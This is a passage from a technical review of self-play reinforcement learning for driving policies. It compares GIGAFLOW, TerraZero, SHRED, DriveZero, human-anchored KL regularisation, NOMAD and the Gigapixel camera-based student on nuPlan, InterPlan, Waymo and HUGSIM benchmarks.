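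GIGAFLOW's policy did better with IDM cars in Waymax, though the scenes and collision rules were different. Distelzweig and colleagues credit its random reward weights, which they call a "compelling solution" to the gap between traffic models. They trained their own network with random weights, but used it mainly as traffic and tested it as a driver only among IDM cars, so their results don't show whether random weights reduce the drop in performance when the partners change.

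That test does show that a heavy collision penalty isn't enough to make a driver safe. The aggressive style had the most collisions, but the cautious style had slightly more than the normal one. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that hesitating in dense traffic can cause collisions.

### A planner that does not count on others to react

Distelzweig and colleagues propose adding a rule-based planner to the self-play policy, without any further training. The combined planner chooses each action as follows:

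1. PDM-Closed generates 15 plans with different target speeds and simulates the next four seconds of each.
2. It gives a plan zero points if the car would collide, leave the road or make no progress. If any plan scores above zero, the car follows the best one.
3. If all 15 plans score zero, the program takes the eight actions that the self-play policy considers most probable.
4. It simulates each of these actions for one second and picks the best result.

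All these simulations assume that the other cars keep their current speed and direction. The planner therefore never selects an action that relies on another car braking for it. Copies of the self-play policy might brake in that situation, but unfamiliar drivers might not.

In the interactive scenes, this lowered the car's at-fault collision rate from 4.0% to 0.5% among IDM cars and from 4.6% to 2.9% among SMART cars. The share of goals reached also fell, from 80.2% to 66.7% with IDM and from 81.5% to 75.4% with SMART. The total score still rose because the car drove more comfortably and kept to its lane better. With replayed traffic, the car still caused a collision in 14.6% of scenes.

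Simulating the policy's actions for longer than a second lowered the score in interactive scenes. Distelzweig and colleagues think the car becomes too cautious in these longer simulations because of the assumption that nobody reacts to it. A person merging into a dense queue, for example, has to expect that somebody will leave a gap.

### Scripted partners and difficult scenes in TerraZero

*TerraZero* changes the traffic during training. Its authors, at the software company Applied Intuition, use what they call population play: copies of the policy share the road with scripted road users, and the mix varies from scene to scene. It includes:

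- IDM cars with default, assertive or cautious settings, which can change during an episode;
- cars that compare several plans, as PDM-Closed does;
- pedestrians who use crosswalks or walk across the road elsewhere;
- parked cars, crashed cars, construction zones and loose obstacles.

Each learned driver also has its own random reward weights and four random factors that scale its acceleration, steering and top speed by 0.5 to 1.5, a wider range than in GIGAFLOW. Drivers observe their own factors. The simulator has separate motion models for cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, but the policy that TerraZero tests as a planner controls only vehicles.

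This policy scored 94.19 on nuPlan's Val14 scenes with IDM traffic, compared with 93.8 for GIGAFLOW. It avoided at-fault collisions in 99.0% of scenes, compared with 98.4% for GIGAFLOW, but made slightly less progress.

The improvement was much larger on InterPlan, a set of nuPlan scenes made harder with construction zones, accidents, jaywalkers, and situations that require overtaking or changing lanes in dense traffic. TerraZero's policy scored 70.87 on the 80 official scenes, while the best earlier planner, which was rule-based, scored 63.66. The self-play policy that Distelzweig and colleagues trained on nuPlan maps scored 42.10.

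The gap of almost 29 points between the two self-play policies can't be attributed to varied partners alone, because the policies also differ in network size, reward, vehicle dynamics, obstacles and penalties for breaking traffic rules. *TerraZero* reports no comparison run without the scripted partners. It attributes the InterPlan result to practice with difficult scenes, and notes that InterPlan's scenes resemble those in training. A policy can learn to get round obstacles by practicing in construction zones, regardless of how the other cars are controlled.

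TerraZero had also trained with cars similar to those in InterPlan, whose traffic uses the IDM with conservative and assertive settings. Its high score therefore shows that a policy can learn to handle this kind of traffic, but not that it can handle unfamiliar drivers. The researchers adjusted the policy's reward weights and vehicle factors for each benchmark, without retraining it.

*TerraZero* trained five policies on maps from different sources, including Waymo, nuPlan and just five artificial CARLA towns, and tested them on Waymo scenes and four nuPlan cities. Average realism ranged only from 0.720 to 0.731 across the five policies, and average safety among replayed traffic from 0.722 to 0.740. The policy trained on the five towns scored close to the others, so a large collection of real maps seems to matter little for these measures. However, each combination of policy and test location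 covered only about 100 scenes, and none of the scenes came from InterPlan.

One of the policies trained only on maps of American cities, but in Singapore, where people drive on the left, it did as well as a policy whose training included Singapore. As in GIGAFLOW, the lane directions and the reward already give the policy the local rule, so this result doesn't necessarily show that a driving convention transferred.

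### Learned pedestrians and cyclists in SHRED

In the same simulator, *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained cars, pedestrians and cyclists together. Unlike GIGAFLOW's pedestrians, SHRED's can turn while standing still, move at up to 3 m/s and are penalized for being on the road outside a crosswalk. Cyclists have their own motion model and get a small reward for riding near the edge of the lane. A car's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian.

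All three types share the part of the network that processes the scene, but each has its own memory and set of actions. Learned pedestrians can react to cars, unlike the pedestrians in the Tartu simulator.

Chang and colleagues compared SHRED with a vehicle-only policy trained on the same maps with the same vehicle dynamics and vehicle rewards, but with scripted pedestrians instead of learned ones and no cyclists. On InterPlan's 80 official scenes, SHRED scored 67.50 and the vehicle-only policy scored 54.19. On a larger set of 335 scenes, SHRED scored 70.14 and the vehicle-only policy scored 66.65.

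This comparison is the best evidence here that changing the training partners improved driving among unfamiliar road users, because the maps and vehicle rewards stayed the same. But two things changed at once, so it's unclear whether the learned pedestrians or the cyclists made the difference. It is also unclear from the paper's description whether both policies trained for the same length of time.

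The gain also comes from few scenes. The 13.3-point lead on 80 scenes is equivalent to getting a full score instead of zero on about 11 scenes, and the 3.5-point lead on 335 scenes is equivalent to doing so on about 12. If the larger set includes the official 80, those 80 account for nearly all of the gain, and the two policies scored almost equally on the other 255.

TerraZero's policy scored 70.87 on the same 80 scenes after training with scripted pedestrians, so learned pedestrians aren't necessary for a high score. Its training also included construction zones and crashed cars. Training on the right kinds of scenes may therefore help as much as training with more lifelike partners, but nobody has varied the two separately.

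Chang and colleagues did test the parts of SHRED separately for realism, with the learned policy controlling all the road users:

| Version | Realism, all road users | Realism, vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Full SHRED | 0.721 | 0.742 |
| Same dynamics for all types | 0.718 | 0.739 |
| Same rewards for all types | 0.714 | 0.733 |
| Same dynamics, rewards and network parts | 0.686 | 0.699 |
| Without random starting positions and goals | 0.711 | 0.725 |

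Making either the dynamics or the rewards the same for all agents had little effect. The large drop came when both were the same, but that version also removed the separate network parts, so the table can't show how much each change contributed. These tests don't measure how a policy handles unfamiliar partners, because the same policy controlled every agent in each test.

### A policy that trained without copies

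A driving policy can also learn from varied traffic without self-play. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the car maker Xiaomi, describes a policy called DriveRL that drove only one car per scene during training. The other road users followed nuPlan recordings in half of the training scenes, and IDM controlled most of the other vehicles in the rest. The scenes and goals came from recordings, but the policy learned by reinforcement rather than by imitating the human drivers.

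DriveRL scored 94.25 on Val14 with IDM traffic and 95.16 with replayed traffic. Its IDM result is slightly higher than the scores of TerraZero and GIGAFLOW, so copies of the policy are not needed to do well on this benchmark:

| Policy | Other road users in training | Val14, IDM traffic | InterPlan, 80 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with simple reward | Copies, replayed pedestrians and cyclists | 67.2 | 42.1 |
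| SHRED, vehicle-only | Copies, scripted pedestrians | – | 54.2 |
| SHRED | Learned cars, pedestrians and cyclists | – | 67.5 |
| TerraZero | Copies, scripted cars and pedestrians | 94.2 | 70.9 |
| GIGAFLOW | Copies with random weights and lapses | 93.8 | – |
| DriveRL | IDM cars and replayed road users | 94.3 | – |

Only the two SHRED rows form a controlled comparison. The policy in the top row has a low Val14 score largely because its driving was uncomfortable. It scored 39% for comfort, while it avoided at-fault collisions in 91% of scenes.

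The Xiaomi team also trained a self-play version, in which the policy controlled some of the background cars, each with its own goal, while the rest remained IDM or replayed cars. *DriveZero* calls the benefit on nuPlan "small". This result counts against the idea that copies of the policy are better training partners than simple scripted traffic, at least for benchmark performance.

The team attributes the small benefit to the benchmark, because IDM cars don't negotiate like human drivers and a policy therefore gains little on nuPlan from knowing how to deal with cars that do. This explanation is plausible, and something similar holds for nuPlan's replayed traffic. But if nuPlan can't measure better interaction, the small benefit isn't evidence that self-play improved interaction. The team still uses the self-play version in real vehicles, reasoning that policy-controlled cars respond more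 naturally than scripted or replayed ones.

DriveRL also had the advantage of training with the same kinds of traffic used in the tests. TerraZero's policy had trained with IDM cars too, but GIGAFLOW's policy, which had not, scored less than half a point below the other two. At this level of performance, nuPlan scores are no longer much help in judging which training partners are best.

### How human the test partners were

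Most of the partners in these tests differed from the copies of itself that a policy trained with, but they were no more like human drivers. In the comparison by Distelzweig and colleagues, the aggressive, normal and cautious drivers had realism scores between 0.65 and 0.68, while IDM cars scored 0.67. A policy that does worse with such drivers depends on familiar partners, but the size of the drop in performance doesn't predict how it would do with people.

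SMART comes closest to combining human-like movement with the ability to react. Its realism score of 0.74 was the highest of the simulated drivers, though below the recordings' 0.80. The largest gap was in speed and acceleration. SMART plans half a second at a time, so its cars can also react slightly late to sudden moves.

The realism score doesn't cover which car goes first, but researchers could compare SMART with the recordings at junctions where two cars arrive at nearly the same time. If SMART usually reproduced the human order, the self-play policy's losses in SMART traffic would be much stronger evidence of incompatible conventions.

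Training with more varied partners may also fail to teach agents the order in which human drivers take right of way. Chang and colleagues expect that detailed right-of-way conventions may not emerge when the simulator's dynamics and rewards don't capture them. Agents would then have to learn the order from a rule in the reward or from human data.

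## Experiments that add human driving data

Several groups add recordings of human driving to self-play, and their experiments also test whether pure self-play settles on conventions that people don't share. If half an hour of recordings makes a policy much better at driving among recorded humans, the policy could presumably drive already and mainly learned human conventions from the recordings. But it can also learn how fast people drive and how much room they leave, and it can collide less often simply because it has learned to slow down.

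### How a human anchor works

Cornelisse and colleagues first train the human anchor, their model of human driving, by behaviour cloning and then freeze it. In every situation that the policy reaches in self-play, they compare the two sets of action probabilities and add a penalty for the difference:

loss = PPO loss + λ · average of D(τ, π)

D(τ, π) = Σ τ(a) · log[τ(a) / π(a)]

Here τ(a) and π(a) are the probabilities of action a under the anchor and the policy, and λ, set to 0.075 in the study, controls how strongly the policy is pulled toward the anchor. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more.

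Suppose a car on a side road can either wait or pull out. The anchor has learned from people and waits with a probability of 0.9. The penalty then depends on how often the policy waits:

| Policy's probability of waiting | KL divergence | Penalty with λ = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 3.82 | 0.29 |

Even these small penalties can decide between two conventions that earn the same reward. In a simplified version with a single decision, the policy maximises the expected advantage of its action minus the penalty. If waiting and pulling out are equally good among copies, the policy waits 90% of the time, like the anchor. A large enough difference in reward can still override the anchor. The policy pulls out 43% of the time if pulling out is better by 0.1, and 93% of the time if it is better by 1.

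The penalty closely resembles the imitation term that Lerer and Peysakhovich used in their traffic game. Their term covered only situations in which they had observed the group. An anchor gives action probabilities even in situations that no recording covers, although those probabilities may be poor.

### The first experiments and SPACeR

*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) applied this method to driving. Cornelisse and Vinitsky reported that the regularised policies drove more like people and coordinated better with replayed traffic. The simulator ran at only 2,000 steps per second, so training for 140 million steps in 200 scenes took five days. This made it hard to study how much human data the method needs.

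In SPACeR, Chang and colleagues replaced the small anchor with a large reference model of the same type as SMART, the imitation network that Distelzweig and colleagues used as traffic. The reference model observes the whole scene, while the policy observes only the area within 50 metres. The policy trained in GPUDrive for a billion steps, choosing five times a second from 200 short movements taken from recorded driving. Even the version without an anchor was therefore limited to movements that people had made.

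SPACeR uses the KL divergence in the opposite order from Cornelisse and colleagues, D(π, τ). Suppose the reference model gives pulling out a probability of 0.001 in some situation, because people almost never do it, but the policy does it half the time. The divergence is 2.76 in SPACeR's order and 0.69 in the other. SPACeR's order therefore gives a larger penalty for actions that people avoid, while the other order penalizes a policy more for abandoning something people often do, for example by passing an obstacle only on the right when people pass on both sides.

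The next table compares SPACeR with plain self-play (PPO), Chang and colleagues' reimplementation of the 2024 method (HR-PPO), and two imitation models. CAT-K is SMART with further training in simulation. The motion score covers speed, acceleration and turning. The last column gives the average distance from the human's position in each method's closest attempt.

| Method | Realism | Motion | Interaction | Distance from human |
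|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.710 | 0.327 | 0.751 | 12.7 m |
| HR-PPO | 0.716 | 0.341 | 0.756 | 12.3 m |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 0.411 | 0.779 | 4.1 m |
| SMART | 0.720 | 0.450 | 0.725 | 1.8 m |
| CAT-K | 0.766 | 0.490 | 0.792 | 1.5 m |

Compared with plain self-play, SPACeR raised the motion score by 0.084 and the interaction score by 0.028. By these measures, the human data changed how the cars moved more than how they interacted. Sensible driving can also lower these scores. In one scene, the recorded human turned into a car park, while SPACeR's car drove straight on without touching the kerb and received a lower map score as a result.

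Chang and colleagues also added a reward for each action that the reference model considered likely. This reward had little effect, and on its own it lowered realism to 0.69, compared with 0.70 for the plain task reward and 0.73 for the KL penalty. A reward for likely actions encourages the policy to always choose the most common one, whereas people in the same situation do various things. With the KL penalty in place, removing the reward for reaching the goal raised realism slightly.

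The reference model did not have to be very good. One with a realism score of only 0.636 still produced a policy that scored 0.732, probably because self-play corrected many of the reference model's mistakes.

Cornelisse and colleagues object that pedestrians and cyclists in SPACeR's main experiments followed their recorded paths during training, which makes it hard to separate the anchor's effect from the effect of this replayed traffic. The objection is weaker for the comparison with plain self-play, which seems to have trained among the same replayed pedestrians. It matters more for judging how much human data a policy needs, since SPACeR's reference model had also trained on the full Waymo dataset.

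### Twenty billion steps and half an hour of driving

Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies in PufferDrive for 20 billion steps each, or about 63 years of driving, in up to 50,000 Waymo scenes. Each run took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The policy controlled every road user, so human data could influence it only through the anchor and the recorded starting positions and goals.

The four anchors were trained on 67, 200, 1,200 and 12,000 scenes of nine seconds each, or about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving. Each anchor learned only from the path of the Waymo car, because the recordings of other vehicles contain more errors. An expert driver was at the wheel, so the anchors represent careful professionals better than they represent the public.

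The anchors drove poorly. When the 30-minute anchor controlled all the road users, only 28% of them reached their goals without colliding or leaving the road. The self-play policy trained with that anchor scored 96.8%. It could not have learned this much from half an hour of recordings, so its basic skill must have come from self-play.

The researchers then tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes, first among copies and then with one car among replayed humans:

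| Human driving data | Copies: collided | Replays: at fault | Replays: all collisions | Replays: left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 52 days, imitation only (SMART) | 6.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

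When the policy drove among replayed humans, adding 30 minutes to 3 hours of human data cut its at-fault collision rate from 2.1% to 0.6–0.7%. More data did not lower the rate further. SMART reached 1.6% only with the whole Waymo dataset, and with 30 minutes of data it caused a collision in 12.5% of scenes.

The other columns are less impressive. A collision counts as the policy's fault only if the other vehicle is in front of the policy's car and the policy's car is moving towards it. With 30 minutes of human data, collisions that were not the policy's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%, perhaps because a slower car is more likely to be in the way of a replayed car, which cannot brake. Departures from the road also more than doubled. If no car did both, 3.3% of the pure self-play cars and 3.4% of the cars with the 30-minute anchor either collided or left the road. The 30 minutes of data therefore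 changed who caused the failures far more than how often they occurred. With 30 hours of data, the combined failure rate was 2.5%.

### Less severe crashes and a slower pace

Cornelisse and colleagues also estimated how bad the at-fault collisions were, using the change in a car's velocity at impact:

Δv = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) · (1 + e) · closing speed

Here m₁ is the mass of the policy's car, m₂ is the mass of the other vehicle, and e = 0.1 describes how much they bounce. Two cars of equal mass closing at 10 m/s each change velocity by 5.5 m/s. The risk of serious injury rises steeply when the change in velocity exceeds 6.7 m/s (15 mph), which these cars would reach at a closing speed of about 12.2 m/s (44 km/h).

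| | Pure self-play | With human anchor |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions in 10,000 scenes | 213 | 62 |
| Largest Δv | 14.8 m/s | 7.4 m/s |
| Share above 5 mph | 61.6% | 56.9% |
| Share above 15 mph | 23.3% | 2.0% |

The 2.0% represents only about one collision, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the difference is still large because the pure policy had roughly 50 collisions of this severity. The averages are less trustworthy. The paper reports a mean of 2.10 m/s for the pure policy and 1.78 m/s for the anchored one, but the pure policy's shares in the table imply a mean of at least 2.4 m/s.

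The anchored cars also drove much more slowly. Their episodes lasted 64 steps (6.4 seconds) on average, compared with 38 steps (3.8 seconds) for pure self-play. The human drivers had taken up to nine seconds to reach the same places.

With pure self-play, the car was on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the human, but only 2.4 metres to the side of the human's path. So it mostly took the human's route at the wrong speed, and when it left the route, it was usually swerving around replayed cars. The anchor reduced the average distance ahead or behind to 5.6 metres and the distance to the side to 1.3 metres.

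Realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and then stopped improving. Cornelisse and colleagues also report, from watching videos, that the anchored cars keep larger gaps, avoid cutting in and yield at junctions. They give no count of which cars went first, so the evidence for better yielding is anecdotal.

### Training against recordings, and harder scenes

A policy can also learn human behaviour by training among replayed human drivers instead of copies of itself. Cornelisse and colleagues found that policies trained this way caused collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of scenes with replayed traffic, a lower rate than that of any anchored self-play policy. These policies had learned to drive among cars that never respond to them, and their collision rate rose to 0.8–1.2% when copies drove together and every car responded to the others.

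This comparison supports self-play as a way to learn interaction. It also shows that a policy with a low collision rate among replayed cars is not necessarily compatible with people, because it can achieve that rate by learning to avoid cars that follow fixed paths.

The 10,000 test scenes contain many uneventful drives. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore picked the 200 scenes in which other road users' paths most often crossed the Waymo car's path, and ran each policy ten times in every scene. They also repeated the test with traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM):

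| Human driving data | Replays: at fault | Replays: all collisions | IDM: at fault | IDM: all collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 8.7% | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 6.0% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 5.2% | 3.6% | 6.5% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 4.2% | 2.2% | 5.2% |
| 52 days, imitation only (SMART) | 2.7% | 5.4% | – | – |

The table shows that the anchored policies' lead is smaller in these scenes, although the paper describes it as unchanged. Pure self-play caused about twice as many collisions as the anchored policies here, compared with about three times as many in the ordinary scenes. SMART's at-fault rate of 2.7% falls within the anchored policies' range of 2.1–2.8%, so they no longer have an advantage over imitation.

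Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the short Waymo scenes contain too few difficult encounters to learn from. They suggest adding some drivers who cannot see others, as GIGAFLOW does, or occasionally letting the anchor drive the other cars. They also point out that some replayed cars cut in so abruptly that no driver could avoid them.

The number of training scenes mattered more than the human driving data. In the same 200 test scenes, policies trained by pure self-play and tested among replayed human drivers caused a collision in 46.2% of runs after training on 10 scenes and in 4.9% after training on 50,000. Adding the 30-minute anchor of human data to the 50,000-scene training lowered the rate to 2.6%.

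### Convention or pace

Anchoring the policy to human data also reduced collisions among copies of the policy, from 1.0% to 0.2%. Copies already share a convention, so the anchor must have improved something that is useful with any partner, such as speed or caution. Pure self-play therefore did not fail only because its conventions differed from human ones.

But part of the change was specific to the recorded humans. Cornelisse and colleagues subtract the at-fault collision rate among copies of the policy from the rate among replayed humans. This gap was about 1.5 percentage points for pure self-play and 0.2 for the anchored policies. The results among IDM cars, which adapt to nearly any order at a junction, also suggest an effect specific to humans. In the 200 harder scenes, three hours of human data reduced at-fault collisions by 2.1 points among replayed humans and by only 0.2 among IDM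 cars. With the 30-minute and 30-hour anchors, the reductions among IDM cars were larger (1.0 and 1.6 points) but still smaller than among replayed humans.

A difference in speed alone could produce this pattern, even if the policies followed the same conventions. A car that drives to the human's final position at a human speed passes each point at about the time the human did, when the replayed cars leave room for it. A car that gets there in 3.8 seconds enters the same junction seconds early, and replayed cars cannot brake for it as IDM cars often would. The slower policy therefore does better among replayed cars even if it has not learned which car should go first.

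As in GPUDrive, steep discounting and the removal of cars at their goals strongly reward pure self-play policies for hurrying. The cars can also accelerate at up to 8 m/s², enough to reach 100 km/h from standstill in about three and a half seconds, which few real cars can do. The human data therefore corrected some behavior that was caused by this simulator and its reward.

GIGAFLOW's policy rushed much less than the pure self-play policy in the 2026 study. That policy was 14.1 metres from the human's position on average, while the anchored policy and GIGAFLOW's policy in Waymax were both 5.9 metres away. The tests differ in their traffic and goals, so the exact match is a coincidence. Still, GIGAFLOW seems to have come about as close to human timing without an anchor, by using nine reward terms, random driving styles and slower discounting.

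Cornelisse and colleagues consider GIGAFLOW's approach laborious and brittle because someone has to find and tune every reward term. Half an hour of recordings is certainly less work. But they deliberately compared their method with the simplest possible reward, which makes the effect of the data easy to see but gives little evidence of what the same data would add to GIGAFLOW.

A richer reward may not be enough to replace human data either, since it did not make Distelzweig and colleagues' policy less dependent on its partners. Nobody has tested GIGAFLOW's full method, including its random driving styles, with the same replayed human drivers used to test the anchored policies.

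The anchor also had little opportunity to learn human right of way. Its observations contain lanes, lines and road edges, but no stop signs or traffic lights, so it could not learn to wait at a sign. At most, it could learn to use cues such as speed, distance and junction shape. Two hundred scenes show how fast people drive in almost every second, but contain far fewer encounters in which one driver lets another go first. Twenty observed actions were enough in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game, but they only had to show which side of the road to drive on, which even a car driving alone can reveal.

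On this evidence, pace and caution probably account for much of the improvement, and yielding may account for some. The study does show that self-play rewarded only for reaching the goal produces driving unlike that of people, and that very little human data removes much of the difference.

Two further experiments could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could train an anchor on recordings with every junction encounter removed. If this anchor reduced collisions as much as the original one, the improvement would have come from pace. They could also slow the pure policy to human speed by changing its reward, then measure what the human data still adds.

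Training with several random seeds would also help, because separate runs of pure self-play may settle on different conventions. The 2026 study lists a single training seed and reports the best policies. It also notes that the effect of an anchor's properties on the result is not fully understood, and that success among replays and IDM cars may not carry over to the road.

### An anchor from another city

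Driving conventions differ from place to place, so an anchor from one city may be wrong in another. Wang and colleagues developed NOMAD, a method that adapts a policy to a new city without recordings of how people drive there. They trained a policy to imitate human driving in 3,200 scenes from Boston, then used it as both the starting point for self-play and the anchor. Self-play ran for a billion steps on maps of Singapore. A program placed cars in the lanes and chose their goals, using estimates of local speed limits and traffic density.

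The maps had no speed limits, so the researchers estimated them from the highest starting speed observed on each stretch of map. These estimates came partly from Singapore recordings, but the researchers never gave the policy a local driver's path to imitate.

The test measured how often cars in Singapore reached their goals within nine seconds, with the policy controlling all the moving vehicles:

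| Policy | Goals reached | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Boston imitation policy | 42% | 0.680 |
| Imitation of 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55% | 0.701 |
| Self-play in Singapore without an anchor | 99% | 0.65–0.70 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |

NOMAD's ranges cover versions of the policy from different stages of training. With longer training, the policy reached more goals but drove a little less realistically. Its score for speed, acceleration and turning fell from about 0.51 to 0.42, so self-play gradually made its movement less human even with the anchor in place. A stronger anchor kept the driving more realistic, but the policy reached fewer goals.

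Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. The Boston policy left the road in 36.0% of cases and NOMAD in 0.9%, while collisions fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Singapore's lanes are often narrower than Boston's, and a policy can learn to fit into them without learning any driving conventions.

The policy did learn one local convention, driving on the left. A policy moved from Singapore to Boston without self-play kept to the left and hit an oncoming car head-on, whereas NOMAD's cars kept to the right. The reward has no term for the side of the road. The policy learned which side to use from the map, because every car started in a lane that ran in its direction and had its goal farther along that route.

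Mirroring the map of Singapore, so that its traffic drove on the right as in Boston, raised the Boston policy's success rate only from 42% to 44%. The difference in driving side therefore explains little of the Boston policy's poor performance in Singapore.

A map doesn't show customs such as whether drivers let a merging car in. If two customs work equally well among copies of the policy, the anchor determines which one the policy adopts, as in the side-road example. NOMAD's anchor learned from drivers in Boston, so NOMAD would then apply Boston's habits to Singapore's roads. Wang and colleagues accept that maps alone can hardly capture local driving culture.

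Another version, trained with 3,200 recordings from Singapore, did only slightly better than NOMAD. The small gain could mean that local customs matter little once a policy has learned the roads, or it could reflect the tests, which had few situations in which a custom would matter. All the test scenes came from a single district, and half contained three vehicles or fewer. Traffic was even more spread out in training, where the typical distance to the nearest vehicle was 124 metres, compared with 27 metres in the test recordings.

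When the other cars in Singapore replayed human driving, NOMAD's policy reached fewer goals than it did among copies of itself, though still many more than the Boston policy. Wang and colleagues suggest that NOMAD's policy had learned to merge and yield in ways that rely on the other driver to cooperate. Replayed cars cannot cooperate, so the drop does not show that the policy had the wrong local habits. A better test would use encounters that Boston and Singapore drivers demonstrably handle differently, and check which drivers the policy resembles.

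## From exact simulated observations to cameras and real vehicles

Human data can teach a policy how fast people drive, but the policies in those experiments still received exact positions and speeds, and their cars moved according to a short formula. A real car has to estimate where everything is, and its tyres, brakes and steering behave in more complicated ways.

### What can go wrong between simulator and road

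Training prepares a policy for some of these differences. This table compares GIGAFLOW with the Tartu version of PufferDrive:

| Problem on the road | GIGAFLOW | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Software misses a road user, or something hides it | Policy observes only the nearest 20, but nothing blocks its view | Policy observes the nearest 63 objects, and nothing blocks its view |
| Measurements are slightly wrong | Noise on the driver's own state | Perfect measurements |
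| Map is wrong or incomplete | 40–50% of map points missing at random | Exact map |
| Car responds unusually to the controls | Response varies, and the policy observes how | Response varies by up to 10%, and the policy does not observe it |
| Tyres slip | Fixed cap on sideways acceleration | Random friction limit, which the policy does not observe |

A policy trained with a perfect list of road users doesn't learn that the list can be wrong. Suppose a real car's software misses a nearby vehicle in one camera frame out of a hundred. At ten decisions per second, the vehicle vanishes from the policy's input about every ten seconds, and a policy without memory, such as GIGAFLOW's, briefly drives as if the vehicle weren't there. If the software instead reports a vehicle that doesn't exist, the policy may brake suddenly. GIGAFLOW includes intermittently blind drivers, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues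 leave their experience out of the training data, so the policy learns to avoid these drivers but not to handle errors in its own perception.

Removing map points at random is also milder than many real map errors. Even if half of GIGAFLOW's road-edge points are missing, the chance that a given five consecutive points are all missing is only about 3%. But roadworks can move the road edge along a hundred metres of road, making every point on that stretch wrong.

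GIGAFLOW's policy has handled some realistic errors. The Waymo maps have incomplete road networks, and the recordings behind nuPlan and Waymax contain wrong traffic-light states and obstacles that appear at the last moment. But the positions in these recordings were produced after the drive by automatic labelling tools, which can use later frames to correct earlier ones. A moving car cannot do this.

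Simulated and real cars also differ in delay. GIGAFLOW computes each observation from the current state of the world and applies the chosen action in the same step, whereas a real car needs time to process its images and build up brake pressure. Acceleration changes gradually in GIGAFLOW, which imitates some of the braking delay but none of the image-processing delay. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds.

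The best evidence on vehicle dynamics comes from the Tartu policies. They made no meaningful progress in CARLA until Sisask and colleagues multiplied the steering and acceleration commands in training by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Suppose a car with 2.7 metres between its axles needs to steer at 10 degrees to follow a bend. With a factor of 0.9, the wheels turn only 9 degrees, and the turning radius grows from 15.3 to 17 metres. Unless the car corrects its steering during the turn, it leaves a right-angle bend about 1.7 metres outside its intended path.

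A policy that observes the factor can choose the right command in advance. If the factor is hidden, the policy has to correct its commands based on where the car goes, which also helps in a car with unfamiliar controls. Hiding the factors may not be essential, though, since GIGAFLOW's policy observed them in training and still drove well in CARLA. CARLA is also a simulator, so neither result shows how the policies would handle real tyres.

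### Hiding appearance has a price

One argument for abstraction is that it hides appearance. A policy that receives only boxes and lines cannot learn to rely on how simulated asphalt looks, so a change in the street's appearance does not affect it directly. The idea predates large-scale self-play. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Müller, Dosovitskiy, Ghanem and Koltun, *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction*, among the techniques for moving policies from simulation to reality. *Pictura* also argues that the structure and movement of a scene matter more for learning than its appearance.

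But something still has to turn camera images into boxes and lines. *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Applied Intuition, the company behind TerraZero, argues against doing this in a separate step. It reports that the self-play policy is sensitive to noise because it trained on clean data. A separate perception program also learns to draw accurate boxes without learning which errors matter for driving. Placing a parked car half a metre too far left may be harmless on a wide road but cause a swerve on a narrow one.

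To avoid this separate step, researchers have tried using a policy with exact observations to teach another policy that uses images, or giving a policy images throughout self-play.

### Learning from a teacher with exact observations

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* presents Gigapixel, a simulator that adds simple images to PufferDrive. It draws road users as cuboids, lane lines as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. Because reinforcement learning from these images was still too slow, the researchers divided the training into three stages:

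1. A small teacher network with exact observations trains by self-play for 25 billion steps, with a reward similar to GIGAFLOW's. This takes a day on eight GPUs.
2. A larger student network, which observes other road users only in the simulated images, drives every vehicle for 150 million steps. The simulator repeatedly copies the current scene, lets the teacher drive all the vehicles in the copy, and records their paths. The student learns to predict these paths.
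3. The student adapts to real camera images. For each one, Gigapixel draws the same scene from its labelled positions. The researchers freeze the part of the network that plans the path, and train the rest until the real image produces nearly the same internal features and the same path as the drawing.

The second stage uses DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The student's own mistakes lead it into difficult situations, and the teacher demonstrates how to recover. In a test with a smaller network, DAgger reached a given driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from the same images.

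The student never imitates a human path, but the training still uses some human data. The scenes and goals come from nuPlan recordings, and the reward sets each car's speed limit slightly above its human driver's top speed. That limit gives the teacher a hint of how fast people drive, unlike GIGAFLOW's training, which has no teacher.

The researchers tested the student on two outside benchmarks. HUGSIM reconstructs recorded streets in three dimensions, so the camera images change as the tested car moves. Its score combines progress along the route with safety and comfort. NAVSIM-v2 scores a four-second plan instead of a complete drive, and includes starting positions that differ from the human driver's. DrivoR in the table is the same kind of network trained by imitation:

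| Policy | HUGSIM, all scenes | HUGSIM, extreme scenes | NAVSIM-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 35.7 | 32.5 | 48.3 |
| DrivoR with extra recovery data | 38.1 | 25.8 | 54.7 |
| Gigapixel student | 38.5 | 21.6 | 50.1 |

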